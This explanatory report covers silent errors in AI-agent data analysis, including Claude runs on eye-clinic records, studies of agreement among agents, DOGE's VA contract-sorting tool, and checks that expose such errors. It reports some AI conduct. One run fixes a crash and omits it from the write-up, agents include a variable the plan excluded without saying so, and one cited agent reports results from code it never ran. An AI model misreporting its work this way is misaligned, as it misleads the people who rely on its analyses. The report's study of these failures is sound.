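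The reference analysis asks how long eyes take to reach 70 letters, how long they stay at that level, and how long it takes before they fall to 35 letters or fewer. It relies on three statistical tools:

- A survival curve shows the share of eyes that have not yet had an event, such as reaching 70 letters, at each point after the first injection.
- A hazard ratio, which comes from a method called Cox regression, compares the rates at which an event happens, so a ratio of 1.43 per five letters means that an eye starting five letters better reaches the goal at 1.43 times the rate.
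- Concordance is the share of pairs of eyes for which the model correctly predicts which one has the event first, and guessing gives 0.5.

Wu and colleagues used three prompts. The first supplied only the data and its documentation and asked for research questions. The second named the three outcomes and asked the agent to write and carry out an analysis plan. The third supplied a detailed plan that the researchers had drafted from the published methods. They tried each prompt in three modes of Claude: Chat, an ordinary conversation; Code, which writes and runs scripts on the user's computer; and Cowork, which works most independently and may choose its own programming language. They ran each combination in three separate sessions, for a total of 27 runs, 18 of which were full analyses. The table shows the results of those 18 for the first outcome, reaching 70 letters.

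| Runs | Eyes analysed | Hazard ratio per five letters | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference analysis | 5,978 | 1.434 | 0.749 |
| Own plan: two Chat and three Code runs | 5,794 | 1.44 | 0.749 |
| Own plan: one Chat run that crashed | 5,794 | None | 0.700 after a rerun |
| Own plan: Cowork, most detailed plan | 5,978 | 1.329 | 0.668 |
| Own plan: Cowork, least specific plan | 5,978 | 1.427 | Not given |
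| Own plan: third Cowork run | 5,794 | 1.427 | Not given |
| Supplied plan: four runs | 5,978 | 1.43 to 1.44 | 0.753 in one run |
| Supplied plan: three runs | 5,978 | 1.22 to 1.26 | Not given |
| Supplied plan: one Cowork run | 5,809 | 1.261 | 0.867 |
| Supplied plan: one Cowork run | No output | No output | No output |

### Three errors in the code

An inclusion rule has to specify whether the cutoff value itself counts. In code, `score < 70` excludes an eye with exactly 70 letters, which `score <= 70` would include. All six Chat and Code runs that wrote their own plan used a strict inequality where the reference code did not, so they excluded the same 184 of 5,978 eyes. One of the Cowork runs also ended up with 5,794 eyes.

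Losing 3% of the eyes hardly changed the results. The five runs in the table's second row reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 per single letter, which is 1.075⁵ = 1.44 per five letters, almost the same as the reference. Nothing in the output would have prompted anyone to look for the missing eyes. It is also debatable whether this was an error, because the second prompt did not state the boundary. The supplied plan did state it, and seven of the eight runs that completed that plan had the right number of eyes. (The article's text says that all eight did, but its table gives 5,809 for one.)

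The second error violated an explicit instruction. An eye receives more injections the longer its treatment lasts, so analysts have to handle the injection count carefully. The supplied plan split each eye's follow-up into intervals so that variables could change over time. It also contained an instruction to leave the injection count out of the regression, along with the reason. According to Wu and colleagues, the agent included the count in every run that used this layout.

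In four of the eight completed runs, the hazard ratio fell to between 1.22 and 1.26, so starting with better sight seemed to matter much less than in the reference analysis. In the other four it stayed near 1.43, which suggests that the injection count entered those models in some other way. Including the count could be reasonable, since Fu and colleagues published a hazard ratio of 1.12 for it. But the agents' plan ruled it out, and they didn't report the departure as a decision. Wu and colleagues suggest that language models are better at reproducing what a plan describes than at leaving out what it tells them to omit.

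The third error occurred in a Cowork run that used Python, although the reference code was in R. The run split the follow-up into far too many intervals, producing 83,088 rows (about 14 per eye) instead of the reference's 35,949 (about six per eye). Concordance rose from 0.749 to 0.867.

Extra intervals alone should not change a Cox regression, because two half-intervals with the same values carry the same information as one whole interval. But if the program treats every row as a separate eye when it calculates concordance, it compares many more pairs, and a variable that rises over time, such as the injection count, makes many of those pairs easy to order. This is probably what happened. The error is hard to catch because a higher concordance looks like a better model. The clearest clue was the row count, as it was with the missing election races.

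The same run got the direction of another effect wrong. Its report stated that eyes with better sight at the start kept good vision for a shorter time, called this paradoxical, and offered an explanation. An eye specialist would have seen the result as a reason to check the code.

### What the runs did well

All nine of the agent's plans included the right methods (survival curves and Cox regression) and covered the main variables. The 18 research questions it proposed scored 4.2 out of 5 for importance and 3.0 for novelty. The numbers in its written results matched the program's output in nearly every run. Of the 17 longer narrative reports, eight were satisfactory on every criterion and seven had minor problems. One of the two worst included a claim that the drug aflibercept was better at getting eyes to 70 letters, although the reference analysis found no difference between the drugs.

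The survival curves agreed closely. In every completed run, the median time to reach 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years and the time to poor sight was 8.65 or 8.66 years, in line with the published 2.0 and 8.7. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest that survival curves may be a dependable part of the analysis.

The remaining outcome, how long good vision lasts, makes that less certain. All 17 runs found a median of 0.54 years, but Fu and colleagues published 1.1 years. The two figures may rest on different definitions, such as whether a single bad reading ends a spell of good vision. Agreement among the runs doesn't show which figure applies to a patient.

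### Better plans did not bring better code

A Chat run produced the most precise of the nine plans. It specified that the starting letter score should enter the model as a number, in steps of five letters. But the script treated the score as separate categories and crashed. The agent corrected the problem, ran the analysis again and wrote up the new results without mentioning the crash or the change. The reported figures therefore did not come from the script supplied with them, and rerunning that script would produce an error.

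The most detailed Cowork plan excluded the injection count, but the code included it and produced a hazard ratio of 1.329. The Cowork run with the least specific plan had the right number of eyes and a ratio of 1.427. Nine runs are too few to show that planning and coding skill are unrelated, but they do show that someone who approves a plan still needs to read the regression formula. Wu and colleagues recommend checking it line by line.

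### Flaws in the reference analysis

Wu and colleagues found two weaknesses when they tested the reference analysis. Cox regression assumes that a hazard ratio stays the same throughout follow-up, but several important variables, including the starting letter score, violated this assumption. The single figure of 1.43 is therefore an average of an effect that changes over time. The code also treated multiple rows from the same patient as independent, which can make estimates look more certain than they are.

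The agents repeated both flaws, although they had not seen the reference code. Only one run mentioned the assumption about constant ratios, and none tested it. When the researchers later asked for such checks explicitly, 17 of 18 runs carried them out.

This complicates the scoring, because an agent that had noticed the changing effect and fitted a better model would have reported different numbers, which would have counted as deviations from the reference. Agents that made the same omissions as the original researchers looked more accurate.

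The agent might also have copied the published results from memory, so Wu and colleagues asked the model about the study without giving it any files. It said the analysis covered 5,978 eyes and found a hazard ratio of 1.43, though it may have used a web search. In its own runs, however, the agent reported 5,794 eyes and, in one case, a hazard ratio of 1.329. It was evidently computing its answers, but it didn't check them against the figures it could recall.

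The study covers one agent and one dataset, which people had already cleaned. Raw hospital records would probably have produced more errors.

### What six matching answers are worth

Of the nine runs that wrote their own plan, seven analysed 5,794 eyes and two analysed 5,978, which matches the reference. A majority vote would have chosen 5,794, which differs from it.

In an invented example, each run has an 80% chance of giving the right answer, and a wrong run is equally likely to give any of ten wrong answers. Six runs all return the same number. The chance that this number is right is

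P(right | all agree) = P(all right) ÷ [P(all right) + P(all give the same wrong answer)]

The result depends on whether the runs fail separately or together.

| How errors arise | All six right | All six give the same wrong answer | Chance that the agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently in each run | 0.8⁶ = 26% | 10 × 0.02⁶, less than one in a billion | Almost 100% |
| Always shared by every run | 80% | 20% | 80% |
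| Shared in 5% of tasks, otherwise independent | 34% | 5% | 87% |

Six matching answers are close to proof if the runs' errors are independent, because six separate mistakes would hardly ever produce the same number. But they provide no more evidence than one answer if every run makes the same mistake.

The last row is more realistic. It assumes that one task in 20 contains a trap, such as an unstated boundary, that leads every run to the same wrong answer. Each run is still right 80% of the time overall, so it is right 84.2% of the time on tasks without a trap. All six runs are therefore right about 34% of the time (0.95 × 0.842⁶). Only a quarter of a run's errors come from these traps, but they account for nearly all the cases in which six runs agree on a wrong answer.

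Adding runs makes this worse. If 12 runs agree, the chance that they are right drops to 71%, below the figure for a single run. This is because 12 runs with occasional independent errors will seldom all be right, while a trap leads all 12 to the same wrong answer every time. In practice, an analyst doesn't know how common such traps are, so they can't turn the number of matching runs into a level of confidence.

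### Where shared habits come from

Runs of the same model share its training and default choices. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, measured these choices by giving 150 Claude Code agents the same ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Each agent answered six questions, such as how fast trading volume had grown. Agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. That one choice explained 95% of the variation in their answers.

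Among the Claude agents, 60 of 150 counted shares. When Gao and Xiao gave the task to 35 OpenAI Codex agents, 34 counted shares. The middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points for Claude and 1.7 for Codex. Someone who used only Codex would have seen near agreement and might have considered the decline in volume established, although the answer depends on what "volume" means.

Models from the same company can differ in this way too. To measure how efficiently the market sets prices, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet chose one family of statistics, and every agent running Claude Opus chose another. But all 150 agents fitted a trend line to the data, while 58% of the human teams in an earlier study of similar questions calculated relative changes. The instructions, which specified an average change per year, may have encouraged the trend line. Mixing models therefore reveals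 some habits but not those that all the models share.

Agents can also lose their independence by seeing each other's work. In trial runs, Gao and Xiao's agents found and copied other agents' files, so the researchers had to isolate them. Later, written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread of results. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports had a large effect, but not a sensible one, because agents switched measures in both directions. Among those that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars.

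Analyses can agree because they were all given the same request. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading agents simulated data that contained no effect and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported statistically significant results between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with 5% for a single valid test at the usual threshold. If four agents all report an effect under such instructions, their agreement is almost no evidence that the effect exists.

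Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, deliberately varied the request in nearly 5,000 runs on three datasets. Describing a hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between those told it was implausible and those encouraged to search for a supporting result. Excluding the third of all runs that an AI auditor rejected as invalid narrowed this gap but did not close it.

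### When repeated runs disagree

Disagreement between analyses is easier to use than agreement because it shows that some choice affects the answer. Cui and Alexander (2026) tested this in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* using records of public appointments made by the Canadian province of New Brunswick from 2013 to 2024. The records have inconsistent names, missing values and errors. Six models each had to combine 12 yearly files, work out who had been reappointed, calculate each organisation's reappointment rate, and test whether that rate varied with the number of appointments.

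The models made 480 attempts, ten for each combination of model, prompt and setting. They almost always produced files in the right format, but their estimates fell into separate clusters. Cui and Alexander traced the clusters to differences in how the scripts prepared the data. Some scripts left out files or read the years differently. Others kept rows with no organisation name, or sorted tied records in a different order, which changed which appointment counted as a person's first. When the models' reappointment rates differed from a human analyst's, they were nearly always lower.

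Most attempts found no significant relationship, as the human analyst had, but a few would have led to the opposite conclusion. Results varied even at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's output least random. The models wrote their code in advance and could not inspect results and correct themselves, so an agent that can might do better. The human analysis is also only one reasonable way to analyse the records. In some cases the variation reflects a gap in the instructions, so it is worth running an analysis more than once to find it.

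Repeated runs can also vary when the task has one clear answer. *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues, 2026) comes from deepsense.ai, a commercial AI company with a business interest in how firms choose and check such tools. The benchmark data are public. The researchers simulated a supply chain in which some suppliers deliver poor goods, and asked agents to identify the faulty supplier-product combinations from sales and delivery records. The score is the number of combinations that appear in both the agent's list and the correct list, divided by the number that appear in either. An agent that finds three of four faulty combinations and adds one wrong one scores 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6.

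Fifteen model configurations were each run five times under four conditions, and the average score was 0.36. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort averaged 0.87, and its scores typically varied by 12% of that average. GPT-5.2 at the same effort averaged 0.65 and varied more, typically by 37% of its average. For most configurations, differences between identical runs were a bigger problem than changes in the prompt or the data.

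Łabędzki and colleagues combine the average score *m* and the relative variation *v* in one measure:

utility = *m* × exp(−2.25 × *v*^0.88)

An agent that averages 0.6 gets a utility of 0.45 if its scores vary by 10%, and 0.18 if they vary by 50%. The constants come from research on how strongly people dislike losing money, so the exact penalty is somewhat arbitrary. The formula also uses only scores, so it finds no variation to penalise when an agent names the same wrong suppliers every time, or when it names different suppliers in each run but every list is equally wrong.

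## A review of veterans' contracts that misread their values

A tool that sorted contracts for the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) in 2025 repeated one error within a single set of results, whereas the errors in the eye-hospital study recurred from run to run. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom that obtained the tool's code and prompts, found that the tool had valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000.

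The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides health care to more than 9 million veterans and uses contractors for everything from internet service to nursing homes. In February 2025, President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The VA had about 76,000, so meeting the deadline would have meant reviewing some 2,500 a day. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of government or health care, joined the VA effort on 17 March. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk. He told ProPublica that he used AI to help write the code for the review tool and finished a first version on his second day.

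### From contract text to a ranked list

The tool was a fixed script, so unlike an agent it did not decide its own next step. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's analysis, includes the prompts. The script handled each contract in three steps:

1. It took the first 10,000 characters of the document, or about 2,500 words.
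2. It sent them to an OpenAI model and asked for ten fields, including the contract number, a description, the vendor, the total value, the value for the 2025 fiscal year and the remaining obligations. The model had to write "Not found" for anything it could not find.
3. It sent the same 10,000 characters again with a list of criteria, and asked whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel.

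Under the criteria, direct patient care and "necessary consultants" were not munchable. Work "multiple layers removed" from veterans' care was munchable, as was anything the VA's own employees could easily do. Amendments to existing contracts were marked "N/A".

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia says he gave VA employees a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top and the others below.

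### One value, 1,100 times

According to ProPublica, some of the wrong values came from out-of-date contract files, and others were irrelevant numbers that the model copied from the page. ProPublica says the model "hallucinated" these values, but that word usually means that a model made something up.

One such number could be the small-business size limit, which has its own box on the first page of a standard federal order form. That limit was $34 million for computer services and electronic equipment repair. This is a guess, because ProPublica does not identify the number's origin, but it would explain why so many unrelated contracts had the same value.

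Searching the contract for the reported value would expose an invented number but not a size limit copied from it, so the two errors need different checks. Lee, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *VIDEE*, found clear cases of invention when they gave Claude Code 2,000 news articles to analyse. In three of six sessions that required a multi-step pipeline, the agent never ran its code and reported made-up results, such as 156 mentions of Anthony Fauci.

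Counting how often each value occurs takes one line of code. Contracts for different services rarely cost the same, so 1,100 identical values should have prompted someone to open a few of the files. But counting would not supply the right values or catch an error that occurs only once.

GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, names the Federal Procurement Data System as the authoritative source on federal contracts. The public website USAspending.gov draws on that system. Lavingia's script could have looked up each contract's value there without using a language model.

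Looking up a contract's value in USAspending can also go wrong. GAO has found quality problems in the data, and one contract can have several legitimate values, such as the amount committed so far and the maximum if the agency uses every option. The contract number may also be wrong if a model extracted it. But a gap between $35,000 and $34 million would be hard to overlook. The total looks suspicious even without a lookup, because 1,100 contracts at $34 million each come to $37.4 billion, nearly 5% of what all federal agencies committed to contracts in the 2025 fiscal year.

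The wrong values may not have affected which contracts the model flagged, because the second prompt repeated the contract's text instead of including the extracted value. They could still have misled anyone who used the list to look for large savings. Lavingia acknowledges the errors and says VA staff later corrected them.

### The text after the first 10,000 characters

The script kept at most the first 10,000 characters of each document, using the Python expression `text[:10000]`, which never raises an error when it cuts text. The model therefore judged a 100,000-character contract on a tenth of its text, and the contract still got a complete row in the results.

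The script cut the text to keep it within the model's limits, according to a comment in the code. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI had models that could take more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia replied that he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract. That explains why a single request had to be short, but the script could have split a long contract across ten requests.

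Because of the cut, the tool may also have missed contracts for diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, which the prompt listed as munchable. It flagged very few contracts on those grounds, but procurement experts said such information is unlikely to appear in a contract's first few pages. The low count is therefore weak evidence of how many such contracts the VA had.

Claude Code made a similar cut in one of Lee and colleagues' sessions. Using the early-2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had to find the people and organisations that the 2,000 articles mentioned most. It joined the articles into one text and kept only the first million characters. Only 500 to 700 articles fit, so its counts covered 25% to 35% of the collection. If the files were in order of date or newspaper, those articles would not have been a fair sample.

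The agent may have chosen that limit because spaCy, a language-processing library, by default raises an error on texts longer than a million characters. If so, the agent avoided the error by silently dropping data.

Comparing the length of the text before and after the cut would have exposed the loss in both cases. Counting rows would have missed it in the VA script, because every contract kept its row.

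### Labels without definitions

The prompt did not define what made a consultant "necessary" or how many "layers" separated a service from patient care. Many of the labels depended on these undefined terms. Nearly every justification included some form of "direct patient care", and in a third of cases the justification was that VA employees could do the work. The model flagged several contracts for internet service for reasons like these. The VA had a hiring freeze at the time, and Lavingia conceded that contractors might be better for some of these jobs.

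Some instructions also conflicted. They classed "maintenance of critical medical equipment" as not munchable but "healthcare technology management" as munchable, although hospitals commonly use the second term for maintaining medical equipment.

The model mislabelled some contracts even where the prompt was clear. The prompt explicitly protected many kinds of audit, including audits of medical billing and coding, but the model still flagged many audit and compliance contracts as "soft services". In one case, its output described the work as essential to accurate medical records and billing but flagged the contract anyway.

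The worst example is a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients. The model returned "Not found" for every field, then labelled the contract munchable, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The contract described the lifts as "critical safety devices for employees and patients". The extraction prompt allowed the model to report missing information, but the labelling prompt had no label for contracts the model could not judge. Two lines of code could have sent every contract without an extracted description to a person for review.

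Lavingia revised the prompt to add three clarifications "based on past analysis errors", each telling the model to flag something it had not flagged before. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. Nobody seems to have added a correction for contracts that the tool should not have flagged.

### Review by people with little time

Lavingia's main defence is that the script did not make the decisions. He told ProPublica that no contract ended "without human review", and that he would never recommend running his code and following its output. He also said that 30 days was too short for a manual review and that he lacked the proper tools. VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz said that contracting experts, senior staff and the employees responsible for each contract took part in the decisions.

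This is a reasonable defence of a tool that only sorts a list, provided the reviewers have enough time and information to reject its suggestions. Early in 2025, DOGE sometimes gave staff little time to defend a contract, and one employee recalled having a few hours. An internal email limited each justification to 255 characters. Both accounts predate Lavingia's tool, so they don't show how staff handled his list.

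The VA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, later found similar pressure in the wider contract review and concluded that the terminations generally complied with the requirements (Heckman, 2026, *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*). The government may end a contract "for convenience" whenever that is in its interest, so compliance does not show that the VA could do without the services it cancelled.

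A reviewer with four hours for 200 contracts would have 72 seconds for each. That may be enough to save a contract described as "maintenance of ceiling lifts for patients", but probably not one described as "Not found", which the reviewer would have to open and read.

### Which contracts ended

The published counts of cancelled contracts differ, and some cover decisions the VA made before the tool existed. The first four rows come from a letter published by the Senate Committee on Veterans’ Affairs (2025), in which senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the inspector general to investigate.

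| Date | Source of the count | Contracts | Stated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Leaked VA list of planned cancellations | More than 870 | $2 billion |
| 3 March 2025 | VA announcement | 585 | $1.8 billion |
| 16 May 2025 | VA list for Congress | More than 445 | – |
| 20 January to 30 May 2025 | Committee's minority staff, using federal contracting databases | More than 650 | – |
| September 2026 | VA inspector general | 435 | $1.1 billion |

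Lavingia started on 17 March, so his tool cannot have produced the first two lists. The senators called the May list "riddled with errors".

ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts that the tool had flagged and the VA had cancelled. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, and another was for analysing blood samples in a research project. According to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, the reporters confirmed the cancellations on public contracting websites. The tool may not have been the reason for them, because officials were already choosing contracts in other ways. In June 2025, ProPublica could not tell how many more of the flagged contracts the VA had cancelled or would cancel.

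The inspector general examined 2,210 contract actions, which can be single orders under a larger contract. Mordowanec (2026), in *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*, reports that the VA had ended 435 of them and had reinstated or never terminated the other 1,775. The total is close to the number that Lavingia's tool flagged, but this doesn't show that the two lists are the same. If officials considered ending all 2,210, they kept 80%, so the reviews were more than a formality. However, officials had already terminated some of the actions they kept and had to reinstate them.

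The VA also overstated the value of the contracts it had ended, first reporting $120.9 billion, about 110 times the inspector general's figure (Oliverio, 2026, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*). *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million*, a blog post by Bureaucracy Times (2026), describes one of the errors behind the gap. Sorting the contracts by value would have put that contract at or near the top.

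The tool may not have caused these errors, even though they look like its mistakes. Wrong amounts were common in DOGE's published figures. GAO found that DOGE's website listed $113 million in savings from ended leases, but the entries there added up to $53.5 million. The site also listed a $1.7 billion saving on a defence contract that nobody had ended or reduced.

### What a stronger model would change

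The models in Lavingia's script were already outdated in early 2025. A current model would probably pick the right amount from a page more often, and it would be more likely to follow the written exception for billing audits. It could also read a whole contract at once, but the same script would still give it only 10,000 characters, along with the same outdated files and undefined terms.

A better model might detect that it had no information about the ceiling-lift contract, but it would still have no label for reporting this. The models in TrustDABench also rarely declined to answer, even when they were allowed to. An agent that designed its own pipeline could avoid the fixed cut, but the agent in the *VIDEE* session introduced a cut that nobody had requested.

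OpenAI describes a different design for the agent its finance staff use to read contracts. The agent flags non-standard terms, with its reasoning and references, and people make the judgements. If the VA's list had included the passage each value came from, a reviewer with 72 seconds could have seen whether the $34 million was the contract's price.

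## Checking an analysis before it is used

Several simple checks can expose silent errors. Counting repeated values, for instance, would have flagged the VA's list. Most of these checks detect only one kind of error, and some work only at a particular step. For example, a row count after a join is of little use without the count from before it.

### Row counts and join keys

The easiest check is to print the number of rows before and after every step and compare both with the numbers expected. In the invented benefit file, 1,000 recipients go into an inner join and 900 come out, so the analyst knows that 100 people are missing before calculating any average. A left join that fills the gaps with zeros keeps all 1,000 rows, so this check would not detect the 100 unmatched recipients.

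Added and lost rows can also offset each other in a total, as they did in the 233-row gap in the election study, so counting rows by state and election is safer than counting them for the whole file. The expected counts have to come from a source outside the data, such as a list of counties and races.

Before a join, the analyst should compare the number of rows with the number of distinct keys. If the benefit file has 1,001 rows but only 1,000 distinct recipient numbers, one number appears twice, and the join may double that person's earnings. In pandas, the setting `validate="one_to_many"` makes the join stop with an error when a key repeats in the first table. This test finds only exact repeats, so it misses a person registered under two different numbers and a unique number attached to the wrong person.

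### Match rates by group

The match rate is the share of records that were matched to a record in the other file. In the example it is 90%, which many analysts would accept. Splitting it by whether recipients moved recently gives 100% for the 800 who stayed and 50% for the 200 who moved, so the average may need reweighting.

A low match rate does not always mean the matching failed, since people without jobs have no wage record to find. A high match rate can also be misleading, because a program that links every recipient to the most similar name will reach 100% in every group, even though some of those links will be false. Finding the false links requires checking the links themselves.

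### Clerical review of links

Nobody can carry out clerical review on all of 500,000 links, so the reviewer draws a random sample.

Suppose the reviewer checks 300 links and finds no false match. If a share *p* of all links is false, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

Even if a sample of 300 links contains no false matches, the false-match rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 5,000 of the 500,000 links. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 0.1% would require a sample of about 3,000 links with no false matches. One false match among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, or nearly 8,000 links.

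The bound applies to the whole file and can be far too low for a group within it. If only 30 of the 300 checked links belong to movers, the bound for movers is 9.5%. The bound also assumes that the reviewer recognises every false match. If the reviewer spots only four out of five, the bound for the whole file rises to about 1.2%.

The sample contains only linked pairs, so it can't show how many matches were missed. To estimate that, the reviewer has to sample unlinked records and search the other file for each one, which takes longer than comparing two records side by side.

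Dasanaike had an agent, Claude Code with web search, review 100 of EnsembleLink's links between names in other languages and their English forms. Half came from the quarter of links with the lowest confidence scores. The agent saw both names and the type of entity but not the correct answer. It confirmed 49 links, rejected 20 and left 31 undecided. Its verdicts matched the answer key on 64 of the 69 links it decided. Most of the disagreements involved namesakes, such as two villages with the same name. A second run gave the same verdict on 89% of the pairs. Each run took about 20 minutes and cost a few dollars at most.

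This would probably work less well on a benefit file. The agent could search the web for the people, organisations and places in its data, but most benefit recipients have little public record, and an office should not type their names into a search engine. A 7% error rate is also high when false matches are rare. If three of 300 links are false and the agent wrongly rejects 7% of the correct ones, a person will have to sort through about 21 false alarms to find the three false links.

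### Suspicious values and written rules

A table of the most frequent values in each column, along with the lowest and highest, exposes most missing-value codes. An age of 999 stands out as the highest value, and earnings of exactly zero for 100 recipients stand out as a frequent one. The analyst needs this table both before and after cleaning, because blanking every unreadable entry removes the evidence of what it was. The table is little help with a wrong value that occurs once, or with a code that could be a real value, such as 99 in a column of ages.

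People can turn what they know about the records into executable tests, which are short rules that stop the code when the data break them. For example, a taxi trip cannot end before it starts, and a recipient the office lists as employed should have earnings above zero.

Yan and colleagues built tests of this kind into a system for data agents. The system won't combine two tables of several rows each unless the agent specifies how to pair the rows, which would have prevented the 25-row table made from two top-five rankings. It also rejects a filter on a value that does not occur in the column. If a column contains only "USA" and "Canada", an agent that searches for "United States" gets an error message listing those two values. This second test applies only when the system has listed every value in the column, since a preview of ten rows can't show that a value is absent.

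Over 1,054 tasks, the system made 289 silent errors and DS-STAR made 405. The tests contributed to this difference, although the two systems also differ in other ways. When Yan and colleagues switched off the tests and the repairs they trigger, the count rose from 289 to 377. Faulty joins and other transformations fell from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%, but errors of scope and selection, such as using the wrong file or the wrong years, fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A program can detect that a join has no condition, but it can seldom determine from the data whether the user meant calendar or financial years.

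### Official totals and planted records

Comparing the finished figure with a published one can reveal a large error from any step, including a failure to load a file. It is a poor test for small errors because official figures often use different dates, definitions or populations, or leave out small counts, as Nevada's precinct results do. An analyst therefore has to allow some difference, and a 10% allowance would let through both wrong averages in the earnings example. A total can also look right when missed matches and false matches cancel out.

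An analyst can test the whole pipeline by planting records. The analyst adds, say, 20 invented recipients with known wages, misspells their names in one file the way clerks do, and checks whether they reach the final table with the right wages. To test for false matches, the analyst can instead plant people who have no record in the other file, much as Dasanaike removed the true records of one voter in five. This method detects only the kinds of fault the analyst thought to plant. The analyst also has to remove the invented people before the real run so that they aren't treated as real recipients.

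### The earnings example, check by check

The table applies these checks to three wrong versions of the earnings analysis. It assumes that the benefit file lists all 1,000 recipients as employed and that an official report gives their mean earnings as $20,000.

| Check | Unmatched people dropped: $21,000 | Blanks set to zero: $18,900 | Blanks set to the matched average: $21,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
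| Row count after the join | 900 of 1,000 | No warning | No warning |
| Unique keys | No warning | No warning | No warning |
| Match rate by group | 50% for movers | 50% for movers | 50% for movers |
| Most frequent earnings | No warning | 100 zeros | $21,000 occurs 100 times |
| Rule that employed people have earnings | No warning | 100 violations | No warning |
| Official mean, within 10% | No warning | No warning | No warning |
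| 20 planted recipients | Some missing | Some with zero earnings | Some with wrong earnings |

The rule about employed people finds no violations in the first version because the join has already removed everyone who would have broken it. The match rate, calculated on the benefit file before the join, triggers a warning in all three versions. The planted recipients also trigger a warning in all three, but only because the analyst had misspelled names in mind when planting them.

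### Reference tasks

An office that plans to use an agent regularly can first give it tasks that people have already solved. Mathematica, an American policy research company, did this with 35 tasks on microdata from the US Census Bureau's large American Community Survey. *Trusting your LLM* (Nigenda, Dotter and Burns, 2026) reports that some tasks required descriptive population estimates and others required estimates of the effect of one thing on another.

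The population estimates need weights, because people in the survey represent different numbers of people. Suppose a sample consists of one pensioner who represents 200 people and one worker who represents 50. Retired people make up half the sample but 80% of the population. Code that ignores the weights runs normally and returns 50%.

When the models could access the data and run code, they got 75% to 92% of the descriptive tasks right. ChatGPT 5.1 answered every causal task correctly but not every population estimate. Without data or code, the models made large errors, but Nigenda and colleagues used those runs mainly to check whether any model had memorised the answers. Poorly labelled variables and weak documentation lowered every model's accuracy.

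Even the best of these models got about one descriptive task in 12 wrong, so an office would still need the other checks. Newer models may do better, but 35 tasks are too few to establish that they are reliable. By the same formula as for the links, even a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of about 8%. Mathematica offers to help agencies set up such tests, so it has an interest in recommending them.

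### Repeating the analysis independently

In an independent re-analysis, a second analyst starts from the question and the raw files without seeing the first analyst's work. If one uses an inner join and gets $21,000 while the other fills blanks with zeros and gets $18,900, they will find the 100 unmatched people when they investigate the difference. This can uncover choices that neither would have thought to write a rule about. But if both use an inner join, they will agree on $21,000, just as separate runs on the eye-hospital records repeated the same errors.

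Agreement between models can greatly overstate their accuracy, as Dasanaike's work on inferring race from names shows. Three models from different Chinese companies classified the same Florida voters. Pairs of models gave the same answer 86% of the time on average, but the models' average accuracy was 75%. If their mistakes were independent, two such models could agree on at most 0.752² + 0.248² = 63% of voters, so they must have been making many of the same mistakes.

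Agreement still helped identify the hard tasks. Across eight populations, from American voters to Indian village leaders, the models were more accurate where they agreed more (rank correlation 0.98). An analyst with no correct answers to compare against could use low agreement as a warning, but could not treat a high agreement rate as an accuracy rate.

### What human reviewers find

People who receive an AI-written analysis often can't read the code. For *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find the flaws in eight analyses of a television company's sales. The participants saw a plain description of the methods and results. Every task included a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 in basic pay.

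Every serious flaw was missed by at least one participant, and some were missed by all. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed, although spotting this takes no statistical knowledge. When Virk and Liu set out the analysis in numbered steps for a new group, eight of nine noticed. When they added two alternative methods to each step, four of nine did, perhaps because the extra text was technical. These groups are small. Participants also tended to overlook things the analysis had left out, such as the effect of holidays on sales.

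Experts with access to the code find more errors. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours with a published social science study. The studies contained coding errors such as faulty merges and uncleaned variables. Some teams used no AI, some could use ChatGPT freely, and some had to let ChatGPT do the work and could not read the article, data or code themselves.

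| Teams | Reproduced the published result | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT as assistant | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| ChatGPT in charge | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

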